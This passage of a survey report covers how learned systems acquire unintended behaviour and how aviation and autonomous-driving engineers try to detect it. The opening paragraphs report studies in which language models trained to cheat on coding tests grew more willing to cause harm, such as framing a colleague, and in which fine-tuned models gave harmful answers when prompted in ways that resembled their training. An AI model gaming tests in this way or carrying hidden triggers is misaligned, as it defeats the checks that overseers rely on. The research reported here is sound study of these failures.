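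Training on the harmless examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, the rate with the Python instruction was 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it. Dubiński and colleagues also went back to one of the original controls, in which users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose. After training on those examples, GPT-4.1, a later model, passed the standard questions but gave harmful answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar educational explanation. GPT-4o barely showed this effect.

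In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction during training that presents an unwanted behaviour as acceptable, to make the model less likely to generalise from it to other bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this on models learning to solve programming problems whose tests were deliberately incorrect. The models could earn reward by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. Models that learned to cheat without the instruction became more willing to do harm in unrelated situations, such as framing a colleague for misconduct. Models trained with the instruction still cheated, but in other situations they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

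Jose and Stastny also tried to give a model the same message in advance, through about 56,000 artificial documents that described this kind of cheating as useful to developers. The model endorsed the message when questioned, even under pressure, but its answers poorly predicted what it would learn from cheating. After learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents.

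Dubiński and colleagues found a side effect of training models with such an instruction. The models could still give harmful answers when a later instruction resembled the one used in training, and sometimes when it only asked them to be direct and honest. The method reduces the problem, but developers who use it need to test with many different instructions.

### More data and larger models

Many engineers would reply that training larger models on more varied data would address these problems. Fewer situations would be unlike anything in training, and rules that work only by coincidence would no longer fit the data. Waymo's crash record suggests that a learned system with enough experience can handle most situations on the road.

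Langosco and colleagues found that a CoinRun agent did far better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a separate replication in which an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was placed.

But the original training levels were already varied. The game's designers had it generate levels automatically, with different layouts and obstacles, so that agents would learn to generalise. None of that variety helped, because the coin's position never changed. Somebody had to realise that position mattered, and a team faces the same difficulty when it chooses the rows of a HAZOP table. A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues was also less encouraging, because an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept using location as a guide until the cheese could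 appear anywhere in quite a large region.

Larger networks and more data made image-recognition failures less common but did not determine how each copy of a network would behave. BiT got 55.5% of pixelated photographs right, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. It also got twice as many ObjectNet images right. BiT's copies varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images, but more on images with altered contrast.

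The evidence on whether larger models are more susceptible to emergent misalignment is mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and susceptibility rose with size. Turner, Soligo and colleagues had earlier produced the effect in models with half a billion parameters, using different data. In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues reported no clear relationship with size across eight models and 13 sets of training examples. On their scale, where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, the highest score was 0.565, for a model with 14 billion parameters, while the two newest models scored 0.079 and 0.001.

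Those last two scores are the best evidence that the problem is shrinking, but the lower one may be partly due to the fine-tuning method. That model's design differs from the others, and the method changed only some parts of it, so the harmful examples may have had less effect. The other new model still became markedly more deceptive.

More varied data can also make the remaining failures harder to find. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 80% of them ordinary and 20% for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to the standard questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful, compared with none for a road trip. The ordinary recipes had probably prevented a good deal of harm, but a tester who had not seen the training data would have had little reason to ask about fishing.

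## How aviation checks for behaviour that no requirement asked for

A tester can only guess which questions will expose a rule hidden in a network's weights. Hand-written software is easier to check because engineers can read its rules, and civil aviation has long taken advantage of this. DO-178C, the guidance that US and European authorities accept for airborne software, requires developers to show that their software meets its requirements and to account for anything in it that can't be traced to a requirement. How much they have to do depends on the software's level, which is set by the worst effect a failure could have and runs from A for catastrophic effects, through D for minor ones, to E for none.

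### Tracing code and measuring the tests

Developers refine the requirements until they are detailed enough to program from, and record which requirement each piece of code serves. Testers then write tests from the requirements alone, because a test based on the code would tend to repeat the programmer's mistakes. A tool records which parts of the program run during the tests. The team must explain or remove any code that did not run.

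Take a much simplified version of the spoiler logic on the Airbus that overran the runway at Warsaw. The requirement is that the spoilers extend when both main legs are loaded or the wheels are turning, and otherwise stay retracted. The program has five lines:

```
1  if (left_loaded and right_loaded) or wheels_turning:
2      extend_spoilers()
3  else: retract_spoilers()
4  if service_mode:
5      send_sensor_log()
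```

Unlike the first three lines, the last two don't trace to any requirement. Perhaps a programmer added them in the workshop to find a loose wire and forgot to remove them.

For the most critical software, DO-178C requires *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC). Line 1 contains a decision made up of three conditions, one for each signal. The tests must make the decision come out both true and false, give each condition both values, and show that each condition can change the result on its own. Four tests are enough:

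| Test | Left leg loaded | Right leg loaded | Wheels turning | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Extend |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stay retracted |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stay retracted |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Extend |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the left leg, tests 1 and 3 only in the right leg, and tests 3 and 4 only in the wheels. The result changes within each pair. Testing every combination would take eight tests here and 1,024 for a decision with ten conditions, but MC/DC often needs only one more test than there are conditions.

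A weaker rule, requiring only that the decision come out true in one test and false in another, would let some mistakes through. Suppose the programmer had typed "or" between the two legs where the requirement calls for "and". Test 1 and a test with all three signals off would satisfy the weaker rule, and the faulty program would pass both but fail Test 2.

No requirement mentions service mode, so all four tests leave it off, and the coverage record shows that line 5 never ran. The team should not just add a test that switches service mode on, because no requirement says what should happen then. If mechanics need the log, the team writes the missing requirement, reviews it for safety and tests it. If the log is only for use on the ground, the team shows that line 5 cannot run in flight. Otherwise, the team deletes both lines.

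Test 2 matches the landing at Warsaw, when the right leg was loaded, the left leg was in the air and the wheels were not turning. The program passes because it keeps the spoilers retracted, as the requirement specifies. Full coverage can therefore expose surplus code without revealing that a requirement is hazardous. It can also miss a fault that appears only at certain values. Any test of Ariane 5's alignment routine would have run the line that converted the horizontal bias, whether or not the simulated rocket was moving fast enough to make the conversion fail.

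Testers hardly search level D software for surplus code. Cofer (2023) points out in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that they treat the software as a black box and check it against its requirements, but do nothing aimed at finding unintended functions.

### Why coverage fails for a neural network

A small neural network for keeping an aircraft straight on the runway illustrates the problem. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examines this network. It takes 128 brightness values from a camera image and passes them through layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons. Its two outputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between the aircraft and the runway. If every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, training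 has to set 2,290 numbers.

The code that runs the network is mostly repeated multiplication and addition. A developer can trace this code to a requirement to calculate the two outputs, but cannot trace any of the network's 2,290 numbers to a requirement such as ignoring shadows on the runway. Every image also passes through essentially all of the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage.

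Some researchers count neurons instead of lines of code and choose tests that activate every neuron at least once. Goodloe, in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, considers this easy to achieve but not very meaningful. A network's response to an image depends on how its neurons act together, and a handful of images can activate every neuron while testing very few of the combinations.

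The unintended behaviour is in the function the network has learned. A network that stops the taxi for deep water and one that stops it for wide water could run the same code, with the same coverage, and differ only in their weights. A team that finds a bad response can't remove it by deleting a line of code. It can retrain the network, but that may change other responses too.

### Intent, Correctness and Innocuity

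In December 2015, the FAA sponsored a workshop that led to a more general test for approving aircraft software and electronics. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019), a NASA document, explains the three properties that resulted. A product has *Intent* if the written description of its intended behaviour correctly and completely captures what its stakeholders need, including what the safety assessment and regulations require. It has *Correctness* if it does what that description requires under foreseeable operating conditions. It has *Innocuity* if anything built into it beyond what the description calls for has no unacceptable impact.

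Innocuity is needed partly because a reused component may do more than the new product needs, as the alignment routine on Ariane 5 did. Holloway also wants it to cover requirements that come from design decisions rather than from the original needs, since such requirements can introduce new hazards.

The spoiler program shows how a product can have Intent and Correctness without Innocuity. Suppose the stakeholders have corrected the requirement since Warsaw and the program moves the spoilers as it should. Somebody leaves service mode on, so during the landing the program sends its log over a data line that it shares with the wheel brakes. The log delays the brake commands, but the spoilers still extend on time and the program breaks no requirement for them.

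Arguably, the requirements should have protected the data line, so Intent had failed as well. Innocuity would add little if the record listed everything the software must not do, but specifications rarely include such lists, as Leveson observed. Examining two surplus lines is also much easier than predicting every harm that surplus code might cause.

Correctness applies only under foreseeable conditions, which Holloway defines as all known normal and abnormal conditions. The wording of Innocuity has no such limit, but an impact counts as unacceptable only if it compromises the safety assessment, which starts from the failure conditions that analysts have identified. A team that overlooked a hazard could therefore wrongly conclude that a surplus part was harmless.

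The framework also assumes that stakeholders know enough to express what they need. Developers must state this assumption but don't have to justify it. At Warsaw it would have been false, because the people who specified the braking logic had not anticipated such a landing. Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown that the three properties are sufficient for approval.

In *From Skepticism to Understanding* (2025), Daw and Holloway tried to correct five misreadings of the properties, including the beliefs that they are new, too abstract to use, or relevant only to aviation. They reply that the properties restate long-established principles and that other industries already pursue the same aims. They list 14 applications, but these are mainly case studies, including one that assessed a drone's geofencing system after it was built.

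Some people also expect to show the properties by completing a checklist. That works when an industry agrees on what a safe product has to achieve, but the developer of a novel system has to justify the goals as well as show that the system meets them. Others equate the properties with technical qualities such as robustness. In Daw and Holloway's scheme, the degree of robustness the product needs belongs to Intent, evidence that the product achieves it belongs to Correctness, and the product's safety on inputs beyond the tested range belongs to Innocuity.

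Innocuity has been compared with the aims of ISO 21448, the car standard on functional insufficiencies. The comparison is loose because that standard also covers gaps in the specification, which would be failures of Intent.

One of their cases is a network that monitors the battery in an aircraft's backup power supply. Its developers could not fully show Intent or Correctness because they could not establish that their data represented the conditions of use. They did show Innocuity, which is possible when the surrounding system keeps a wrong output from doing serious harm. In this case, the worst effect of a failure was minor. Innocuity is much harder to show when a wrong output could steer an aircraft off the runway.

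### Applying Innocuity to the runway network

Paul and colleagues, a team from General Electric companies, chose the runway system for that reason. The system is hypothetical, and their report is not FAA policy. Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, feed separate units that each contain an input filter and a network. A flight management computer compares the three results and sends steering commands to the autopilot. The team rated the system level A because losing steering after touchdown, or steering the wrong way, could be catastrophic.

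Innocuity was applied to a network's behaviour because the network's surplus parts could not be identified. Any response that could contribute to an unacceptable impact counts as a failure condition, even if it is an occasional error that developers expect from a network. The developers must identify every failure condition and write a requirement to handle each one, either in the component or in the equipment that receives its output. If they succeed, no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact.

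The logic is sound, but the conclusion holds only if the list is complete. Paul and colleagues concede that completeness is hard to prove for systems operating in the real world. Their example list includes inputs unlike the training data and ordinary disturbances that the training data left out. For the disturbances, they require developers to vary the training images in all known ways that could affect the output. Neither the list nor the requirement would cover an unknown disturbance.

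The three units are meant to help with errors that nobody has listed. If all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles, the flight management computer has to announce a failure. But if the units use copies of one network, they may make similar errors and therefore agree. The example network was trained on about 179,000 simulated images of one runway, and its mean squared error on test images was 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under cloud. Since it gets dark for all three cameras at the same time, the units' errors could increase together. Ariane 5's two inertial units also failed together. Separately trained networks might be less likely to do so.

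Paul and colleagues present the three units only as a simple illustration. They leave open how to define an abnormal image for the input filter, how to estimate a network's failure probability, and how to test whether a set of images represents the conditions of use. A developer would need at least a partial answer to each question before relying on the argument for a real aircraft.

### Learning assurance

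The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concentrates on how developers produce the neural network. Under *learning assurance*, developers have to show with adequate confidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the component meets its requirements, and that it copes sufficiently well with new and disturbed inputs. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the process that EASA worked out with Daedalean, a Swiss flight-software company.

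For the runway network, the developers would begin with requirements for accuracy and for the runways, weather and light it has to handle. They would collect and label images to match, and divide them into sets for training, for comparing candidate networks and for the final test. Before training, they would choose the designs to try, the measures of success and the equipment. They would then train the candidates, select one and test it on images they had not used in the selection. They would pass the failures they found to the safety assessment.

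The chosen network still has to run on the aircraft's computer, which usually differs from the machines used for training. Engineers may have to compress or convert the network, so they check its accuracy again, along with its speed and memory use. The last step is an independent check that the developers used the data properly and that the data matches the requirements.

In effect, developers trace the requirements to the data because they cannot trace them to the weights. This can reveal an obvious omission, such as a lack of night images when the system is required to land at night. It works less well for a feature that nobody thought to include in the requirements. Reviewers checking CoinRun's training levels against a requirement for variety might well have approved them even though the coin was in the same place in every level.

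EASA also asks for measurable limits on how much a network's performance may change on new data. Such a limit usually concerns average error on data of the same kind as the test data, and that average can be very low even if the network responds dangerously in rare cases. If a network made one catastrophic error in every million images, a test on the 26,396 images set aside for the runway network would have about a 97% chance of showing no such error.

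Developers therefore need other evidence too. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) lists what a regulator might ask for, from the quality of the data to the behaviour of the finished component, but it does not specify how much evidence would be enough for a given level of risk.

EASA has limited its first approvals to components below levels A and B, trained in advance on labelled examples. The FAA has started with individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, in which a small network replaces a more demanding calculation and suggests efficient cruising altitudes. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would satisfy the regulations. They chose this function because the network only advises the pilot, which puts it at level D, where even conventional software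 faces little scrutiny for unintended functions. The agreement provides useful experience, but it does not settle how to approve a network that controls an aircraft.

### Proving something about every input in a region

Tests sample a network's inputs, whereas *formal verification* can cover all of them within stated limits. Goodloe gives the general form:

∀x ∈ D: y = f(x) ⇒ φ(x, y)

D is a bounded region of inputs, f is the function the network computes, and φ is the property to prove. The formula means that for every input x in D, the output y has property φ.

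Consider a network with one input and two neurons:

y = max(0, x − 2) − max(0, x − 5)

Suppose y is a steering angle that must never exceed 3 degrees when x is between 0 and 10. Each neuron is off when its expression in brackets gives zero and on otherwise. Up to x = 2, both are off and y is 0. Between 2 and 5, only the first is on, so y is x − 2, which is at most 3. Above 5, both are on and y is (x − 2) − (x − 5), which is always 3. The property therefore holds for all the infinitely many inputs in the region, which no amount of ordinary testing could show.

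With 300 such neurons, there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Tools such as Reluplex and its successor Marabou eliminate large groups of combinations without examining each one. *Abstract interpretation* saves work by calculating a range that is sure to contain the true outputs. In the small example, the first term lies between 0 and 8 and the second between 0 and 5. Treating them separately puts y between −5 and 8, which is correct but too wide to prove that y never exceeds 3. A more precise method would prove it but would need more calculation.

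The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Researchers trained 45 networks to replace its large table of advice, which cut the memory needed from about 2 gigabytes to less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn in either direction.

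In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used Reluplex, which they had created, to check ten properties of these networks. They proved that 42 of the networks would never choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and approaching at high speed. Those 42 proofs took just under eight hours in total, but proving that a single network would give no warning about a sufficiently distant aircraft took about 50 hours. Some checks ran out of time, and others found inputs that violated the property being checked.

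The proofs are much stronger evidence than tests at a few distances would be, but they cover only the region that Katz and colleagues chose. The proof about an approaching aircraft does not apply at 1,400 feet.

In a later analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network, Cofer's team used Marabou to show that the aircraft always turned away from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Cofer calls this unintended behaviour, in the ordinary sense of the term. The FAA has used a narrower definition in meetings with industry. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it described a model's output as unintended if the input was outside the model's operational design domain, and as intended if the input was inside it. An oncoming aircraft is surely inside the domain of a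 collision-avoidance system, so that definition would class the failure to turn as intended.

Network size seriously limits this kind of analysis. In 2023, Cofer thought developers might be able to justify the absence of unintended behaviour in networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, but not yet in complex networks that process images. The runway network is an exception only because its creators made it small enough for Marabou to analyse. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, reduced each image to 128 by 256 greyscale pixels, and averaged the brightest pixels in each of 128 blocks, so the network never receives the runway's other details. Newer tools can handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they typically prove only that slight changes to a particular image will not change the classifier's answer.

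That kind of robustness is popular with researchers partly because they can write it down:

∀x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ ⇒ N(x) = N(x₀)

Here x₀ is the original image, N is the classifier, and δ is the largest change allowed. A network that misclassifies the original can still satisfy the formula by making the same mistake on every altered version. Goodloe points out that proving the network recognises a hummingbird would require a mathematical specification of a hummingbird, which nobody knows how to write.

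Collision avoidance is more suitable because engineers already build such systems by conventional means and can state what counts as safe advice. Even there, a tool can check only the properties that somebody has written down. A network could satisfy all ten of Katz and colleagues' properties and still give bad advice that none of them covers, just as the HAZOP table could miss hazards in rows that nobody had added. Faster computers would allow checks of larger networks and regions, but people would still have to write the missing properties. The network's designers can also add a separate mechanism that replaces its advice during flight when necessary.

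### The joint standard

Since 2019, a committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, has been developing a standard for machine learning that SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. Its central concept is learning assurance. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025. The committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication that June. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents, including one on use cases, are due in June 2027.

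The delay is awkward for EASA, which wanted the standard in time to support its own rules. It has already proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that it is moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. The FAA has a more basic reservation, which is that the draft concentrates too much on how developers produce a network and too little on evaluating the network installed in the aircraft. This is a good point, because two networks produced by the same careful process can still respond differently to an unusual input. But evaluating the finished network brings back the problems of coverage and proof, so regulators will probably need evidence about both the development process and the finished network.

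The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will also exclude levels A and B, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for them. A developer therefore could not use the draft standard for the runway network at level A, even with a pilot ready to take over the steering. EASA (2026) has consulted on broader guidance, in which it explores reinforcement learning and operations with no person present.

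## Estimating the risk from conditions never yet seen

Engineers can write proofs, tests and requirements only for conditions that somebody has thought of. A record of past operation also includes any unanticipated conditions the system happened to meet. Statisticians can use this record to estimate how often harmful or unfamiliar events will happen, as long as the future resembles the past.

### What a run without failures proves

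Suppose a taxi completes n trips without a failure, and each trip has the same unknown chance p of failing. If the trips are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is small when p is large. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 trips without a failure the bound is 1%, and after 3,000 it is 0.1%. The formula does not require a list of the ways a trip can fail, so it covers failures that nobody has imagined.

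*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same reasoning to road deaths. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 0.0000000109 deaths per mile). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough to show the same for the injury rate.

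Even 275 million miles is an optimistic estimate of the testing needed, because cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. Cars ten times safer would still have at least one death about a quarter of the time. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths.

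Fleets have grown since 2016. At the same pace, the 3,871 cars in Waymo's June 2026 recall would cover 275 million miles in about four months. But those cars were already in service, so evidence gathered this way comes too late to justify releasing them.

### Using what engineers knew before the test

The 3/n bound leaves out everything engineers learned before the cars went on the road. Bayesian methods can include that knowledge. An assessor uses it to give a probability to every possible failure rate, then updates those probabilities as results come in. But with few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and hardly anyone could justify a full set of them.

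*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires less. The assessor states only a limited belief that the evidence can support, and the method then uses the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with it. In an example from Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, engineers are 90% confident that their cars are 100 times safer than human drivers. They might base this on a simple back-up system that can stop the car and that they have verified separately. The method places the other 10% at a death rate only just worse than the human one, because death-free driving would soon count against a much higher rate. After 69 million miles without a death, the calculation is:

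| Possible death rate | Probability before the test | Chance of 69 million miles without a death | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times better than human drivers | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.893 |
| Just worse than human drivers | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.047 |

The first product is 95% of the total, so the engineers can be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. They reached that confidence with a quarter of the RAND mileage. If they had started with only 10% confidence, they would have needed 476 million miles, more than the RAND figure.

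The saving is only as reliable as the evidence for the initial 90% confidence. Verifying the back-up system on dry roads and in shallow puddles does little to support a claim about floods. The method also penalizes failures heavily. After one death, supporting a claim of about 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles takes 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion if the assessor had started by treating all failure rates as equally likely.

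The risk estimate also depends on the quality of the records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record that a car's safety monitor failed, but not whether it missed a danger or intervened needlessly. It finds that assessors who try to use such logs cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

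### The chance that the next surprise is new

Engineers looking for missing requirements also want to know how much they have yet to find. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses the number of kinds seen exactly once, f₁, in a sample of n events:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

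Suppose a taxi company has logged 200 surprises, meaning events that its requirements did not account for, and sorted them into kinds. If 12 kinds appear exactly once, the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%. This is the fraction of logged events that have no match among the other 199, and so would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

The 6% is the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind, so the risk per mile also depends on how often surprises occur. If the 200 surprises occurred over two million miles, the fleet meets one every 10,000 miles on average, and a new kind about every 167,000 miles. A thousand taxis that each drive 200 miles a day would meet a new kind roughly once a day.

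Related formulas estimate how many new kinds a longer log would contain. According to *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), one well-known version works well until the additional sample is as large as the original, but can become unstable beyond that. The company could therefore reasonably forecast its next 200 surprises, but not its next 2,000.

The result also depends on how the company sorts its log. A mattress, a ladder and a sofa in the road could be three kinds or one. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, studied this effect in data from wearable motion sensors. They divided 14 activities into 78 states by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. With still finer distinctions, about 95% of the probability fell in states with fewer than five examples. The true share was probably higher, because they estimated each state's probability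 from how often it appeared in the data, which gave states that never appeared a probability of zero.

### Severe surprises and rare ones

A low chance of meeting new conditions does not limit how much harm those conditions could cause. Two companies might both calculate a 6% chance, although one has yet to meet a few odd-looking traffic cones and the other a collapsed bridge. In the earlier harm-rate calculation, Good–Turing helps estimate how often a system leaves familiar conditions, but not the chance of harm when it does. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each state by its possible consequences. This is useful for states that engineers know about and have rarely observed, but nobody can weight a state they have not thought of.

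A long tail of rare kinds also makes the search much slower. Imagine two cities where a fleet meets surprises at the same overall rate, once every 100,000 miles:

| | City with 10 kinds | City with 10,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of each kind | Once per million miles | Once per billion miles |
| Surprises in 10 million miles | About 100 | About 100 |
| Kinds found | All 10, almost certainly | About 100 |
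| Good–Turing estimate | Nearly 0% | About 99% |
| Surprises left after repairs | Almost none | About 99% |

The bottom row assumes that engineers repair every kind of surprise they have found. In the second city, the fleet would have to drive about 700 million miles before repairs halved the rate of surprises. Philip Koopman calls this the *heavy tail ceiling* in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) and argues that it could prevent a company from reaching acceptable safety only by driving and fixing the failures that occur. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) adds that finding enough of the unknown hazards before release might cost more than any company could afford. Nobody knows how long the tail is on real roads, but a log in which most kinds of surprise appear only once strongly suggests that it is long.

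### Results from recorded traffic

In a master's thesis written with the Dutch research organisation TNO, *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios* (2019), Celin tested such estimates where the right answer was known. The data came from 20 people driving a 46-kilometre route near Amersfoort. Celin divided the road around the car into twelve cells and classified each scene by which cells contained another vehicle. With at most six other vehicles, there are 2,510 possible classes.

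The 23,412 recorded scenes included 616 of those classes, 163 of which appeared only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next scene belongs to a new class is therefore 163/23,412, or about 0.7%. The chance is this low even though the drivers had met only 24.5% of the possible classes, because most of the missing classes were crowded arrangements that seldom occur. For example, the drivers met only four of the 924 arrangements with six vehicles.

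Celin also used three formulas from biology to estimate the total number of classes, which put the share already seen at 13.5%, 33.5% and 51%. For scenes with at most three vehicles, where the drivers had met 294 of the 299 classes, the formulas gave between 96% and 99.5%. They were therefore accurate when the drivers had seen nearly every class and unreliable when many remained unseen, which is when a safety team most needs them. Everyone drove in daylight and dry weather, so a company can infer nothing about rain or darkness, even from the 0.7%.

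Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, worked with about 14,000 three-second recordings of German motorway traffic, which software had sorted into categories. They imagined that the data lacked one category and calculated how many recordings they would need to be 95% sure of seeing every category, including the missing one. If the missing category made up one recording in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 recordings. The 3/n rule gives the same figure.

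For a missing category that made up one recording in 1,000, the number was 3,853 with 64 known categories but 35,773 with 253, because some of the finer categories were very rare. Fine categories therefore require more data, while coarse ones can hide a dangerous difference. Roßberg and colleagues had also balanced the recordings so that staying in lane, changing left and changing right were about equally common, so the frequencies do not match those in ordinary traffic.

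A set of scenarios can cover everything on a known list and still be incomplete. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) reports that a collection of more than 200,000 motorway scenarios in ten categories could reach 100% coverage under certain conditions. That figure depends on which aspects of driving the researchers chose to measure, and they left the completeness of the data to future work.

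### Counting surprises in service

Koopman suggests in *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) that companies track how often surprises occur, much as software teams have long tracked how many bugs they find each week. A surprise here is a gap in the requirements or something in the surroundings that nobody knew about, not an ordinary programming error. Companies already record *disengagements*, when a safety driver takes over or the system gives up control, but someone has to investigate each one to decide whether it was a surprise.

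Surprises that occur every hour during testing will probably occur about as often after release. If 300,000 hours pass without one, the 3/n bound gives a rate of at most one per 100,000 hours. A rising rate could mean that an update has made the software worse or that the streets have changed. Koopman would also want evidence that the car usually recognises trouble and responds safely, since the rate will probably never reach zero.

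UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies to use *safety performance indicators*. Each one links a measurement and a threshold to a claim in the *safety case*, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. For example, a taxi company might claim that its cars fail to detect deep water at most once per million miles. Over two million miles, it should expect no more than two failures on average. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, the chance of three or more failures is about 32%, so three could easily be bad luck. The chance of six or more is under 2%, so six would be good reason to doubt the claim.

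*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that the aim is to detect such weaknesses and update the fleet before anyone is hurt. But UL's *Intent and key principles* says that the standard does not set acceptable levels of risk, so somebody else has to choose the thresholds. An indicator also has to measure a named quantity, so a company can count undetected floods only after it has thought of floods. A count of surprises, however, can include events that fit no existing indicator.

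### Where the assumptions break down

All these estimates assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same, but streets and traffic change, and the software changes faster. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test miles as evidence for a reliability claim only if the cars ran the same version of the software. In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) warns that every software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate earlier experience.

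Taken strictly, this would make the RAND calculation almost useless for a fleet in service. At the pace RAND assumed, 3,871 cars cover about 16 million miles in a week. A week without a death would show only that the death rate is below about 18 per 100 million miles, which is 17 times the rate for human drivers.

That is too strict if most of the software is unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues offer a compromise. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million miles in their example without a death. If engineers are 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it needs another 19 million miles without a death to support the same claim. If they are only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. The Waymo release that led cars to move off too early at stopped school buses shows why a company shouldn't just assume 99% confidence.

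Events also tend to come in clusters. Suppose 120 of the 200 surprises in the taxi company's log were cars stuck at dark traffic lights during a single power cut. Counting the power cut as one event leaves 81 events. It also brings the number of kinds seen only once to 13, so the estimated chance of a new kind rises from 6% to 16%. Salako and Muhammad describe even successive decisions by one car as at best approximately independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) extended conservative Bayesian inference to allow for dependence by treating the chance of a failure straight after another failure as a separate unknown.

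Finally, the estimate depends on staff recognising surprises. If they notice only half of them, the true rate is twice the recorded rate. They are also more likely to overlook unfamiliar kinds, which would make the Good–Turing estimate too low. Koopman therefore recommends investigating near misses and odd behaviour that did no harm. Outsiders have less data, because public US crash reports do not include the miles driven, as Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo point out. Even a company with complete logs can mistake less careful reviewing for a safer fleet. It could check by slipping staged incidents into the recordings and counting how many its reviewers report.

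## Finding unintended capabilities in general-purpose AI models

A taxi company can log unexpected behavior because it knows what its cars are supposed to do. A general-purpose model isn't trained for a single task, so its developers have no complete list of its functions. One user might ask it to draft a will and another to repair a web server, although nobody wrote a requirement for either. Testers therefore have to find out what the model can do.

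Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) complain in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that researchers seldom define "capability". They cite the 2025 International AI Safety Report, whose definition covers both the tasks a system can perform and how well it performs them.

### Unintended, unanticipated and unwanted capabilities

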